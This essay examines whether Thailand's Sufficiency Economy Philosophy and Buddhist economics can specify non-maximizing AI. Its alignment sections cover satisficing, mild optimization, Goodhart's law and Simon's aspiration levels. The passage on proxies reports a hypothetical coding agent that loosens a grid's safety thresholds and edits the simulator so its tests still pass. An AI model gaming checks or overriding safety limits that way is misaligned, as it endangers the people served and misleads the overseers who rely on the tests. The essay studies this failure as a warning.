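# Can moderation-centred development philosophies guide the design of AI that does not maximize?

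## Maximizing agents and what a specification must supply

Most agents in artificial intelligence (AI) research are maximizers. A designer supplies a score, and the agent picks the course of action with the highest expected score. Some philosophies of economic development hold instead that people and nations should aim for enough rather than the most. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend, have separately proposed agents that stop short of the best available outcome. Few authors have written about both, and whether the philosophies can help design such agents is an open question.

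The Sufficiency Economy Philosophy (SEP) is a Thai doctrine that King Bhumibol Adulyadej brought to national attention around the time of the 1997 Asian financial crisis. It holds that households, firms and governments should act with moderation, reasonableness and resilience, on the basis of knowledge and integrity. Buddhist economics, a term the economist E. F. Schumacher popularized in the 1960s and 1970s, is a looser body of writing. Its proponents judge production and consumption by whether they serve well-being, and distinguish craving (tanha) from the desire for true well-being (chanda).

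Neither tradition was developed with machines in mind. A designer who turns to them needs a specification, a statement of wanted behaviour precise enough that two builders working from it would make agents that act alike. "Take only what is enough" is far less precise than that. The maximizing agent, which moderation would replace, helps show what is missing.

### What a maximizer does

An objective is the score that ranks outcomes for an agent. In 1955 the American economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, set out the textbook account of choice before criticizing it. The agent has a set of possible actions, a set of possible outcomes, a number V(s) for the value (or utility) of each outcome s, and a probability P(s | a) that action a leads to outcome s. The expected utility of an action is the average of the values, weighted by probability:

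EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) · V(s), summed over all outcomes s.

A maximizer takes the action with the highest expected utility, however small the margin. It prefers a 90% chance of 10 points of utility, with nothing otherwise, to a certain 8, because the gamble has an expected utility of 9. It would prefer a certain 9.01 to either.

This picture is influential largely because of a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s, which shows that if a person's preferences satisfy a few consistency axioms, some utility function represents them. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that such results constrain designers less than many alignment researchers have assumed. They hold that rational agents need not satisfy the axioms, and that agents with globally coherent preferences are only one of several workable designs. If they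 are right, a builder can give up maximizing without making the AI irrational.

### When the score is slightly wrong

Designers rarely have a formula for what they want, so they give the agent a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. The agent is scored on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The outage count falls while the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises.

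To illustrate the pattern with invented numbers, suppose the grid has 40 protective shutdowns a year, each causing a loss of 1 unit, and that a blackout causes a loss of 1,000 units. Suppose also that the agent can loosen the thresholds by up to four notches.

| Notches loosened | Shutdowns avoided (the proxy) | Yearly chance of a blackout | Expected blackout cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
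| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.2% | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.5% | 5 | 15 |
| 3 | 30 | 2% | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 40 | 10% | 100 | −60 |

Up to two notches, the proxy and the benefit rise together, and an engineer with records from that range would find an almost perfect correlation. A maximizer goes to four notches because that raises the proxy score from 30 to 40, and it leaves the utility company 60 units worse off than if it had done nothing. The best setting for the company earns half the available score. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking what it stands for when it is optimized hard.

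*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a positive correlation between a measure and its target, over some reference set of cases, does not establish that the policy with the highest expected measure also has the highest expected target value. It also cautions that not every proxy becomes harmful and that stronger optimization does not always make things worse. In the table, for example, four notches would be the right answer if the chance of a blackout stayed at 0.5% from the second notch onward.

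Even a slightly wrong proxy can sometimes cause a maximizing agent to pursue the wrong goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines an agent that can head for a terminal goal or stay at an instrumental one, a state that matters only as a step on the way. In its main example, once the proxy grants even a small reward for the intermediate state, the policy with the highest average proxy reward stays there. This happens because the feasible long-run behaviours form a triangle, and maximizing selects the corner farthest in the direction set by the objective. If that direction turns slightly past a critical angle, the optimal policy jumps from one corner to another.

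Marklund and colleagues grant that a designer can typically patch any particular failure in the proxy after finding it, but they prove a lower bound on how much information about the designer's true preferences a safe proxy must contain. The bound is a product of two factors. One grows with the number of bits needed to pick out a single safe outcome. The other is roughly the number of safe outcomes the designer would have to list, as a contingency plan, before reaching one that the agent can bring about. For the grid, they suggest a list of perhaps millions or billions. The proof assumes that the value of one outcome carries no information about the value of any other, which is a strong assumption, since people judge similar outcomes alike. A second theorem relaxes this slightly by assuming that values are constant within known clusters of outcomes but still independent between clusters.

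Their model also gives a reason to limit optimization. Suppose the agent weighs proxy reward, multiplied by a number λ, against the distance between its policy and a default policy that embodies no information about the world or the designer's wishes. With a small λ it barely departs from the default, and with a large one it approaches a full maximizer. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, some proxy and some λ give a better expected result than the default, however little the designer can communicate. They call this Goldilocks' law. The two-notch case in the table is a small example. The theorem shows that a good λ exists but not how to find it. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that developers therefore need a principled limit on optimization. This leaves open where to set that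 limit.

### Three things that "moderation" can mean

A designer who wants a more moderate agent could change any of three things, and the word covers them all.

A bounded objective is a goal that the agent can meet in full, after which more of the measured quantity adds no value or reduces it. Mild optimization is a way of choosing that does not push the objective as far as possible, whatever the objective is. A limit on means restricts what the agent may use or disturb along the way, such as money, energy, computing power and other people's property. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) uses separate symbols for the agent's value function, g, and its optimizing power, k, which helps to distinguish the three. Bounding the objective changes g, mild optimization keeps k low, and a limit on means removes options regardless of how well they score.

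An agent can be moderate in one of these ways and extreme in the others. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) imagine a system told to make paperclips. With no limit on the number, it uses every resource it has. Told to make only 1,000, it uses every resource to check that it made 1,000 and that its sensors were not faulty. Given a penalty for side effects, it puts the same effort into keeping bystanders from noticing it. Mildness alone does not guarantee safety either. The entry *soft optimizer*, in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes an AI told to paint one car pink, and notes that a merely mild system might hit on a low-effort plan that still fills galaxies with pink cars. The entry recommends combining all three: a small and clearly achievable goal,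 a penalty on impact, and mild pursuit of both.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) miss this distinction in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They write from post-growth economics, a school critical of the pursuit of GDP growth in wealthy nations, and urge AI developers to replace optimizing with satisficing. By this they mean meeting several thresholds at once, none of which can substitute for another, without pursuing any single objective to the extreme. Their model is the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", a ring between a floor of human needs and a ceiling of environmental limits. They find a paperclip-style disaster harder to imagine from an AI tasked with getting humanity into the ring than from one that maximizes GDP. They may be right, but a bounded objective such as the ring does not determine how hard the AI should push to reach it, or to make certain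 of staying there. Nor do the resource caps and compute budgets they also favour, which limit the AI's means.

### From satisficing to mild optimization

Simon objected to the maximizer for a different reason. He wrote that there was no evidence that people facing choices of any complexity perform the calculations the theory requires. His alternative starts by reducing the value scale to two values. A man selling a house decides that $15,000 is acceptable. This is his aspiration level, and offers at or above it count as 1 and lower ones as 0. Offers arrive one at a time, and he takes the first that meets it. Simon answered the objection that a rational seller prefers $25,000 to $16,000 by arguing that the seller may have to accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next, and that a two-valued scale can be a fair approximation to a finer one.

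In two chess positions that Simon tried, a sequence of sixteen moves allowed about 10²⁴ legal variations, but looking for a good move instead of the best one left fewer than 100 to examine. The method also works for values that have no common scale. Someone comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige can set a minimum level for each and accept any job that meets all three, without weighing them against one another. These levels rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. In a 1956 sequel on the environments in which organisms choose, Simon used the verb "satisfice" for this behaviour and contrasted it with optimizing.

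Simon's satisficer stops searching early because further search is beyond its abilities or not worth the effort. A very capable machine may have neither reason to stop. Having an aspiration level also doesn't, by itself, rule out maximizing. In an appendix, Simon calculates the acceptance price that maximizes expected proceeds for a seller who knows the odds of future offers. On any given day, this price equals what the seller can expect to get by waiting. A maximizer could use it as an aspiration level and look just like a satisficer from the outside.

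The phrase "mild optimization" entered alignment research around 2016. Taylor and colleagues made it one of eight research problems, asking how to build systems that pursue their goals "without trying too hard". They listed it separately from impact measurement. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the agenda that July, explains that mild optimization limits the resources that go into a decision, while impact measurement limits how much change the system decides to cause. The Arbital entry on mild optimization is undated, but it is probably from the same period, since *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* puts the end of the project in 2017. The entry lists more than a dozen rival names, including "good-not-great optimization" and "optimehzation".

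Taylor and colleagues pointed out that many systems of the time were mild only because they lacked the power to be anything else. Others were mild by design. Game designers cap how far ahead a chess program searches so that human opponents have a chance, and engineers stop training a model early so that it does not fit its data too closely. Taylor and colleagues called the subject wide open and listed candidate methods, including satisficing, as discussed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of a set of ordinary actions.

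### Five questions

Simon's procedure contains most of what a builder would need to know, and the rest can be learned from how proxies fail. Together they suggest five questions that any usable specification of moderation has to answer. None of the authors above lists them.

1. What does the agent measure?
2. What level of each measure is enough?
3. How does it choose among options that all reach the level?
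4. What does it do when levels conflict, or when no option reaches them?
5. Who sets the levels, and who may revise them?

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent told to buy ten pieces of fruit, oranges or apples or both, for at most one euro apiece. If the agent buys o oranges and a apples at a total cost of c euros, the acceptable results are those where o and a are at least zero and c ≤ o + a = 10. This instruction specifies what to measure and how much is enough, so it conveys more than "buy a reasonable amount of fruit" would.

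A specification of which baskets are acceptable leaves open which of them to buy. Ten oranges for nine euros is acceptable, and so is a basket of five apples and five oranges for six. One builder might have the agent choose at random and another might have it take the cheapest, and the two agents would behave quite differently. The second agent is a maximizer again, because it minimizes price, and it may well buy rotten apples because it does not measure ripeness. Dima and colleagues regard the open choice as an advantage, because a designer can use it to apply safety criteria. Simon also left the choice open, remarking that no theory predicts the order in which people examine their options. This is harmless for a chess player who has found a forced mate, since any other forced mate also wins. The risk is greater when the acceptable options differ in something that matters and that the agent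 does not measure.

Now suppose every stall charges €1.20. The agent could pay twelve euros, buy nothing, or look for another market, and the instruction does not specify which. Simon's organisms either lower their aspirations or widen the search. Lowering the standard is sensible when buying fruit, but could be disastrous when the standard is a grid's safety margin.

The grid example also shows why the specification must set who may change the levels. Marklund and colleagues' agent did its damage by changing safety thresholds that protected the network. In Simon's account, the organism adjusts its own aspirations, raising them whenever satisfactory options are easy to find. A very capable agent would find nearly everything easy, so if it revised its levels by this rule, they would keep rising until the agent was hard to tell from a maximizer. Simon himself drew no conclusion about powerful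 machines.

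## What Thailand's Sufficiency Economy Philosophy specifies

SEP grew out of farm trials and irrigation works, and its official definition came later. King Bhumibol began testing fisheries, dairy schemes and new crop varieties in the grounds of his Bangkok palace early in his reign, and by 2000 there were more than 30,000 royal development projects. The fullest recent account is *The 6th Thailand Human Development Report* (2024). The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) commissioned it and Thailand's foreign ministry co-chaired its project board, so it is sympathetic to SEP, but it includes the official definition.

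### From a speech to a definition

In 1974 the king warned that a country that pursued only rapid expansion, without checking that its plans suited its people, would face imbalances and perhaps a crisis. He said people first needed an occupation and a reliable living. UNDP dates these remarks to 4 December, while the Bangkok Post's *Sufficiency economy a bedrock legacy* places the first mention of the idea in a graduation speech at Kasetsart University that July.

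Thailand's economy had grown by an average of 7.6% a year for four decades when the financial crisis struck in July 1997. Two million people lost their jobs almost at once, and the economy shrank by around 14% over the next 18 months. In his televised birthday speech on 4 December 1997, the king said that people had been crazy about becoming an economic "tiger", and that the important thing was to have "enough to survive". The government adopted this as its motto. Over the following two years, a team reviewed his speeches and projects since the 1950s and drew up a definition of the philosophy, which he approved.

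The definition recommends a middle path in life and conduct at every level, from the individual to the nation, especially in helping the economy keep up with globalization. It does not recommend isolation. In 1998 the king said that a family or village attempting full self-sufficiency would be going back to the Stone Age.

### Three principles and two conditions

UNDP defines moderation as "just enough", meaning neither deprivation nor over-indulgence, and within one's capacities. The royal Chaipattana Foundation's *Philosophy of Sufficiency Economy* adds that nobody should do too little or too much at the expense of themselves or others. Luxuries are allowed if a person can afford them. *Generalising the Sufficiency Economy Concept* interprets the principle as restraint on the demand side, and as responsibility to others where resources are limited. The duty to others constrains rich and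 poor alike, but the limit set by "within one's capacities" loosens as means grow, so it constrains the poor much more and would barely constrain a very capable agent.

Reasonableness means examining the reasons for an action and its full consequences, both short-term and long-term, for oneself, other people and the environment. The Chaipattana Foundation says more specifically that people should decide the level of sufficiency rationally, after considering the relevant factors and the likely outcomes. A designer who wants a threshold from SEP must therefore work one out, without a criterion for telling a good answer from a bad one.

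Resilience is a built-in ability to withstand shocks and adjust to change. The original Thai word is a medical term for immunity. In Oxford Business Group's *His Majesty Bhumibol Adulyadej, King of Thailand, on his philosophy*, the king says resilience includes keeping enough money and resources in reserve to get through bad times. The definition doesn't specify the size of the shock or the reserve, which matters a good deal if a machine is building up the reserves.

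The two conditions are knowledge and integrity. Knowledge covers insight and its prudent application, and integrity covers honesty, altruism, perseverance and mindfulness. In 1967 the king compared knowledge to a vehicle's engine and moral principles to its steering wheel. This is sensible advice for a person who already has some moral principles, but SEP takes those principles as given, and an AI designer has to supply them.

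According to UNDP, the king stressed that the elements depend on one another: reasonableness indicates moderation, moderation builds resilience, and resilience is necessary for reasonableness. These statements are circular if read as definitions.

The terms have also shifted. The approved definition has "wisdom or insight" where later summaries have reasonableness, and the Chaipattana Foundation calls the third principle risk management. Samapat, Phrasutthisanmethi and Changcharoen (2025), in *King's Philosophy in Practice*, attach two Pali words to that principle, and one of them, *upekkha*, means equanimity. Equanimity is a state of mind, whereas a household's immunity to shocks depends on things like its savings and water supply, so builders working from the two translations would build different things.

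### A doctrine about how to decide

UNDP says its own "human development" approach, which judges progress by people's ability to live lives they value, is "more about what". It describes SEP as "more about how", in that SEP offers principles for making decisions that will lead to a good result.

SEP therefore cannot replace an agent's objective. Someone still has to supply the goal, and SEP can then guide how hard the agent pursues it and who may be made worse off as a result. In AI terms, SEP is closer to mild optimization and a limit on means than to a bounded objective. Thailand's government uses SEP this way, taking its targets from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals and treating SEP as its guide to reaching them.

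UNDP regards the doctrine's simplicity as a strength, since a household, a toy manufacturer and a central bank can all use it, but they may use it differently. After the 1997 speech, the officials managing the economy drew on the idea of resilience and built in protection against financial risk. Academic economists drew on moderation and proposed a better balance between growth and social aims. Community groups and activists concluded that the country should pay more attention to inequality and to the powerlessness of ordinary people. All of them could cite the king's words, so the doctrine failed as a specification because it did not determine which of these responses to choose.

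A more definite part of SEP is a list of 27 working principles compiled by senior figures from the royal projects. One of them, "Development According to Steps", calls for building a base of competence and self-reliance before attempting anything bigger. According to UNDP, communities have found working in stages the most useful part of SEP. UNDP's example is Akha Ama Coffee, a social enterprise from a hill village in Chiang Rai, which has never taken a loan and has turned down franchising because it could not be sure of the quality. The company has still grown, and it opened an outlet in Tokyo in 2020.

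A household or firm must reach "enough" before it moves to the next stage, but this rule does not imply that further gains are worthless. Another of the 27 principles is "Economy and Simplicity with Maximum Benefits", so SEP does not reject maximizing altogether.

### The New Theory farm

The doctrine's numbers come from a plan for small farms without irrigation. Wannaviroj (2018), in *Selected Appropriate Decision Support Tool for Sustainable Rain-fed Agriculture*, traces the plan to a royal visit in November 1992 to a village in Kalasin province, where lack of water kept rice yields very low. The first sketch divided ten rai (a rai is 1,600 square metres) into three for a pond, six for rice and one for housing. In January 1993 work began in Saraburi province on a larger version of 15 rai (2.4 hectares), about the size of the average smallholding. The press called the plan the "New Theory",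 although academics, charities and local farming experts had proposed similar schemes before, as Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs notes in *The New Theory Agriculture*.

The calculation starts from food. A Thai person eats about 200 kg of rice a year, so a family of six needs 1,200 kg. At a yield of 240 kg per rai, that takes five rai of paddy. Another five rai go to fruit trees, vegetables and other crops.

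The king estimated that a rai of crops needs about 1,000 cubic metres of water a year, so ten rai need 10,000. The plan sets aside three rai for a pond four metres deep. Its volume is 3 × 1,600 × 4 = 19,200 cubic metres, which the sources round to 19,000. The remaining two rai are for the house, animals and paths.

The pond holds nearly twice what the crops need because much of the water evaporates. The plan assumes that a pond loses a centimetre a day to evaporation when there is no rain. Wannaviroj takes the dry season as November to April, or 181 days. Over that time a three-rai pond would lose about 8,700 cubic metres and have 10,500 left for the crops, just above the requirement. Seepage would reduce this margin.

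The plan is better known as a ratio, 30:30:30:10 for pond, rice, other crops and housing, which the Chaipattana Foundation offers for farms larger or smaller than 15 rai. Writers often also apply the ratio to the 15-rai farm and quote the figure of 19,000 cubic metres alongside it. The two do not match, because 30 per cent of 15 rai is 4.5 rai, and a pond of that size holds 28,800 cubic metres.

| | Plan in rai (5 rice, 5 other crops, 3 pond, 2 housing) | Plan by ratio (4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 1.5) |
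|---|---|---|
| Rice at 240 kg per rai | 1,200 kg | 1,080 kg |
| Water the crops need in a year | 10,000 m³ | 9,000 m³ |
| Pond volume at 4 m deep | 19,200 m³ | 28,800 m³ |
| Left for crops after evaporation over 181 dry days | about 10,500 m³ | about 15,800 m³ |
| Left for crops after evaporation over 300 dry days | 4,800 m³ | 7,200 m³ |

Real ponds have sloping sides, so they hold less than these volumes, which assume vertical ones. The table still shows a trade-off between rice and water. The first farm feeds six people but has little water to spare. The second has plenty of water in an ordinary year but grows 120 kg less rice than six people need. Neither pond would meet the crops' full yearly need after 300 days without rain, the dry spell planners assumed when they set the four-metre depth. The Chaipattana Foundation concedes that a farm relying on rain alone is "precarious", and recommends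 piping in water from a small reservoir that a larger one can refill.

A more basic problem with the ratio is that a family with less land still needs as much food. Samapat and colleagues describe the New Theory as a division of a one-rai plot, where the ratio would give 0.3 rai of paddy and 72 kg of rice, about a third of what one person eats. The idea of enough is therefore in the calculation behind the percentages.

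Official sources treat the ratio as a starting point. The Chaipattana Foundation calls it a rough formula, to be adjusted for terrain and rainfall. Wannaviroj reports that in 2007 a researcher, Eakawit Jornpradit, used numerical optimization to find the best land split for farms of 10 to 15 rai in each part of Thailand. The pond's share was 12% in the rainy south and 40% in the east. Thailand's agriculture department tried the ratio in 26 areas and found that ponds tended to need 30% of the land or less.

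Two more stages follow once the household can feed itself. In the second, farmers form groups or cooperatives to share rice mills and drying yards, sell their crops together, and run loan funds, health centres and scholarships. In the third, banks and companies lend to these groups and buy their rice directly. Neither stage has numbers like those for the farm.

### How such farms have done

Few measured results exist. Taranet's *The new theory of agriculture for mixed farming system* describes one farm of 5.3 rai on poor sandy soil in southern Thailand, based on a single field visit and an interview with the farmer in 2018. The farmer used 28% of the land for ponds, 19% for rice, 25% for trees and vegetables, and 28% for buildings and animals. Rice output from one rai had risen from 100 to 500, presumably in kilograms, since the farm switched from growing only rice. If the unit is kilograms,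 the farm now grows enough rice for two or three people.

Setting up this farm cost 97,050 baht (about $2,940), half of it for digging ponds, and the work takes at least 260 paid days a year. Government agencies paid part of the cost. Taranet estimates that at most a tenth of the local farmers who have taken up the method did so without material support. The king said the model "was not easy to implement" and that it required perseverance.

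Samapat and colleagues describe a family near Bangkok that gave up 80 rai of expensive leased land and farmed 20 rai using SEP principles instead. Within three seasons, its income rose by 35%. This is only one family, though, and much of the gain may have come from no longer paying rent on the 80 rai.

A larger project in Nan, a hilly northern province, applied the same sequence of stages to whole communities. UNDP reports that the area of farmland with enough water grew almost sixfold, yields rose by 44%, and 97% of households became food-secure. The project also provided engineers, training, and funds for seed and fertilizer. UNDP gives no figures for similar villages outside the project, and new water sources alone might account for most of the improvement.

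The largest study looked at conduct in general, not just farming. In 2018, Thailand's statistical office and two research bodies surveyed 80,000 households about their habits and attitudes without naming SEP. They built an index of how closely each household followed SEP's principles and found that households with higher scores tended to have better income, health, education and happiness. A survey at one point in time cannot show which came first, and having money makes it easier for a household to be resilient. Resilience, perseverance and "explosion from within" (the idea that change should start with the people concerned) each correlated positively with every measure of well-being. Moderation did not, although the study did link it to happiness.

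### Five questions for the doctrine and the farm

The farm plan does much better on the five questions for a usable specification than the doctrine it is supposed to illustrate.

| | General doctrine | Farm plan |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Depends on the activity | Rice, water, land |
| How much is enough | "Just enough", within one's means | 1,200 kg of rice and 10,000 m³ of water a year for a family of six |
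| Choosing among acceptable options | Weigh the consequences for everyone | Some preferences, such as trees that need little care |
| Conflict or shortfall | Seek balance | Eat before selling; in a drought, plant less rice |
| Who sets the levels | Each person or institution | Royal planners set defaults, and farmers adapt them with official advice |

The doctrine defines "enough" only loosely. Samapat and colleagues explain that landowners may judge what is enough by their harvest and salaried workers by their monthly pay, and that each must then keep to a personal standard consistent with the common good. A designer could build an agent that asks its user for such a standard, but the user would still have to come up with it.

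The farm plan can be precise because it deals with measurable quantities. A family can eat only so much rice, a dry season has a typical length, and a pond loses water at a roughly known rate. The plan can therefore calculate a reserve for a specific danger, whereas the general doctrine recommends resilience without setting a limit. The drought rule is equally concrete. Wannaviroj reports that when there is no reservoir to draw on, farmers should reduce the paddy and use the remaining water for vegetables, fruit and trees. Cutting back rice first is slightly surprising in a plan built around it, and nobody could have deduced that rule from the word "moderation".

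The planners did not deduce the rest of the plan that way either. *Sufficiency Economy Philosophy* (2017), from Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes a 2011 interview in which Princess Sirindhorn, the king's daughter, said that her father developed the New Theory by repeatedly trying to solve practical problems, rather than by starting from a philosophy and looking for examples. He tested methods himself until they worked, so that poor farmers would not bear the risk. The dates fit her account, because the farm plan was complete by 1995 and the official definition came after the 1997 crisis. The doctrine summarizes projects like this one but leaves out the quantities, so a designer cannot recover them from it. A designer can more easily borrow the method of calculation, which is to start from a need that can be met in full, add a margin for a stated shock, and decide beforehand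 what to give up first.

The farm plan is weakest on how to choose among acceptable options. The Chaipattana Foundation says the plan aims to "optimize farmland", and once the family has eaten, it may sell whatever is left, with no ceiling on sales or income. *Multiple sources of water for multiple purposes in northeast Thailand* reports that even the right pond size depends less on weather and soil than on prices, available labour and income from other work. It recommends simulating each homestead separately and taking the household's aspirations into account. The missing ceiling does little harm on a real farm, because 15 rai of land and the family's working hours limit how much it can produce. An AI agent following the same plan would have no such limit unless its designer wrote one in.

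## What Buddhist economics says about desire and enough

Writers on Buddhist economics describe a limit that the New Theory farm lacks, a point past which consuming more leaves a person worse off. To find it, they consider motives as well as quantities, asking where a want comes from before asking how much would satisfy it. Several economists have since put parts of this thinking into equations, which keep the limit but leave out most of the psychology.

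### Schumacher's formula

According to *E. F. Schumacher and the Making of Buddhist Economics, 1950–1973*, Schumacher's time in Burma prompted him to write the essay "Economics in a Buddhist Country". His better-known *Buddhist Economics* (1966) first appeared in a handbook on Asia and became a chapter of his book *Small Is Beautiful* in 1973. The book has come out in 27 languages.

Schumacher complains that economists measure the standard of living by annual consumption, although consumption is only a means to well-being. A rational person would seek "the maximum of well-being with the minimum of consumption". Clothes, for instance, should keep people comfortable and look attractive while requiring as little cloth and toil as possible. He recommends draping uncut material instead of complicated tailoring.

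Read literally, the formula is impossible to satisfy, because no single choice gives both the most well-being and the least consumption. Suppose one outfit gives a person 10 points of well-being, two give 15 and three give 16. Well-being is highest with three outfits, but consumption is lowest with none. Schumacher puts it better elsewhere in the essay, describing Buddhist economics as the study of how to reach "given ends with the minimum means". If the given end is 15 points, the answer is two outfits. But someone still has to choose 15, and an agent that then uses as little cloth as it can is a minimizer, much like the fruit buyer who brings home the cheapest apples even if they are rotten.

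Schumacher avoids such results by bringing in other values. He thinks it barbaric to make anything ugly or shabby. He wants little toil, but he also believes work develops people's abilities and makes them less self-centred, so he would put full employment ahead of maximum production. An agent instructed to economize on labour could not tell toil from worthwhile work, as a human reader can.

He also writes that the obstacle to liberation is attachment to wealth rather than wealth itself, and craving for pleasant things rather than enjoyment of them. He does not explain how to tell craving from enjoyment.

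### Two kinds of desire

The Thai monk P. A. Payutto gives the fuller account in *Buddhist Economics*, which shares its title with Schumacher's essay. He uses tanha for the desire for pleasurable experience and for the things that feed the sense of self. He says tanha has no limit, whereas chanda, the desire for true well-being, has one.

He illustrates the first with the legend of King Mandhatu, who grew bored after 84,000 years as emperor of the earth and moved on to rule a heaven. When he tired of that, he accepted half of a better heaven, where he outlasted 36 of its divine kings. He then began plotting to murder the next king and take the other half, but he fell to earth and died, still unsatisfied.

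The two desires also conflict at an ordinary dinner. People eat to nourish the body, but the desire they notice is for taste, which can lead them to eat too much or choose food with harmful additives. Payutto distinguishes a thing's true value, its ability to meet the desire for well-being, from the artificial value that craving and conceit give it. In AI terms, pleasure is a proxy for nourishment and overeating is a case of Goodhart's law, though Payutto does not make this comparison himself.

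Payutto regards *mattaññuta*, knowing the right amount, as the defining characteristic of Buddhist economics. The right amount is "the point at which human satisfaction and true well-being coincide". Neither satisfaction nor abstinence alone is a good enough guide. A drinker can be satisfied and ill. Monks who eat once a day earn praise because one meal is enough for their purposes, but a monk who made no use of his frugality would only be mistreating himself. The right amount must also meet basic needs. In one story the Buddha walks nearly 50 kilometres to teach a single poor peasant, and has the city elders feed the man first because hungry people cannot take in the teaching.

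A designer can take from this the idea that "enough" always means enough for some purpose, as in the farm plan's rice calculation. The definition is harder to apply, because it requires finding the point where satisfaction and well-being agree. A machine serving people can observe their satisfaction fairly easily, from what they say and buy. It would need another way to measure their well-being, and a designer who had a reliable one would hardly need satisfaction as a proxy. Payutto adds that the right amount harms neither oneself nor others, including all living things.

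On this account, contentment removes only artificial wants. Payutto answers the accusation that it has made Thais lazy by arguing that true contentment always goes with effort. A contented person saves the time and energy that craving would have taken and uses them to make real improvements. He imagines two researchers looking for natural ways to control farm pests. Mr Smith wants the knowledge and enjoys every advance, while Mr Jones wants money and promotion and does the research because he has to.

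Mr Smith has the better motive, but he is an awkward example of a limited desire. Payutto argues that chanda has limits using the example of food, where the body sets the limit. Knowledge has no such limit, and Smith's satisfaction grows with each discovery. An AI system with the same wholesome motive might keep acquiring computers for its research indefinitely.

*The Economics of Enough*, from the International Network of Engaged Buddhists (INEB), has a cruder idea of contentment. It defines satisfaction, "in simplistic terms", as the number of desires a person has achieved divided by the number they have. Someone who has achieved 8 desires out of 10 scores 0.8, and can reach 1 either by achieving the other two or by giving them up. An agent that maximized this ratio would drop every goal that was hard to meet, including its users' safety. Payutto's version rules this out because it requires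 keeping the desire for well-being.

### Craving, aspiration and contentment in the early texts

Koh (2026), in *The Canonical Logic of Prosperity*, compares the early Pali discourses with their Chinese parallels and finds a consistent order in them. Craving gives way to chanda, which Koh translates as wholesome aspiration. Rapture, or joy in doing good, and heedfulness, or steady attention to one's conduct, sustain the effort. The sequence ends in contentment, and the Chinese term for it means "knowing enough".

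Koh calls contentment the "limit-condition" on the other states. Aspiration can slip back into craving and joy into indulgence, and contentment signals that a person has reached sufficiency. In engineering terms, this is a stopping rule, but it has no threshold because the signal comes from a person's insight into their own state. The designer of a machine would have to build a substitute for that insight.

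In Koh's view, most popular accounts recommend compassion, moderation, non-harming and mindfulness without examining how desire changes, although Koh credits Payutto with seeing the main distinctions. Some also prescribe renunciation as a cure for consumerism, whereas the texts set different standards for monks and householders. Monks should be content with any robe, food, lodging or medicine, while householders may enjoy owning things, using them, and being free of debt and blame. The Buddha rated material happiness at less than a sixteenth of the happiness of a good life, as Mendis notes in *Buddhist Equilibrium* (1993), but he did not dismiss it. Mendis also cites a discourse that advises a king to fight crime by supplying farmers with grain and lending traders capital.

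Schumacher seems not to have been strongly attached to the Buddhist label. Wiese (2011), in *Moderation, contentment, work, and alms*, reports a recording in which Schumacher says he might have called it Christian economics, but then nobody would have read it.

Koh acknowledges that the early texts do not settle what moves a person to act once attachment is gone, and that later Buddhists had to address this question when they discussed the compassion of buddhas. An agent that acts well without craving anything is an attractive model for AI, but the tradition gives designers no agreed account of how such an agent works.

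Koh is also inconsistent about whether Buddhist economics involves maximizing. One passage reconceives the economist's utility maximization as "the maximization of well-being". Another describes the economic agent as "a practitioner of sufficiency rather than an autonomous maximizer". Economists who built formal models have followed the first description.

### Preferences with a peak

Mendis drew a "Buddhist Well-being Curve" but gave no equation for it. On the curve, well-being rises as people leave poverty, reaches an optimum, and falls as consumption becomes excessive. He called this a law of diminishing returns, but economists use that phrase for a weaker pattern, in which each extra unit adds less than the one before but still adds something. Under that weaker pattern, an agent that gives up nothing by taking more would always take more. It would have a reason to stop only if well-being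 eventually fell, as it does on Mendis's curve.

Mendis attributes the downturn largely to damaged ecosystems and social imbalance. These harms can often fall on people other than the consumer, whose own curve may then keep rising.

Wiese, an economist at the University of Leipzig, restates Payutto's ideas in terms of the theory of household choice. Textbooks usually assume that people prefer more of every good to less, which economists call monotonic preferences. Wiese attributes these preferences to the person moved by tanha. The person moved by chanda has non-monotonic preferences, so beyond some point more of a good is worse. Wiese points out that economists already accept that someone can have too much cheese or wine.

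Wiese's model of contentment is less successful. It multiplies the utility of every basket of goods by a number that is high for a contented person and low for a discontented one, so the contented person gets more out of the same basket. But as Wiese explains when he introduces utility functions, multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged, so both people make the same choices. An AI agent with this kind of contentment would behave just like an agent without it.

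Another of his models divides the 24 hours of a day among paid work, leisure and meditation. In the model, people spend everything they earn, so their hours of work also measure their consumption.

| | Work (and consumption, in hours of wages) | Leisure | Meditation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person moved by craving | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Buddhist monk | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Buddhist layperson | 13.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

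Wiese chose the underlying weights for illustration, and the monk's four hours of leisure would have to include sleep. The layperson's row still shows that better motives do not guarantee lower consumption, even in a model that a sympathetic author built to represent those motives. Someone who works partly for the satisfaction of the work minds it less, and so may earn and consume more than a person moved by craving. In a further version, the layperson gives some of the income away.

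### Lim's welfare function

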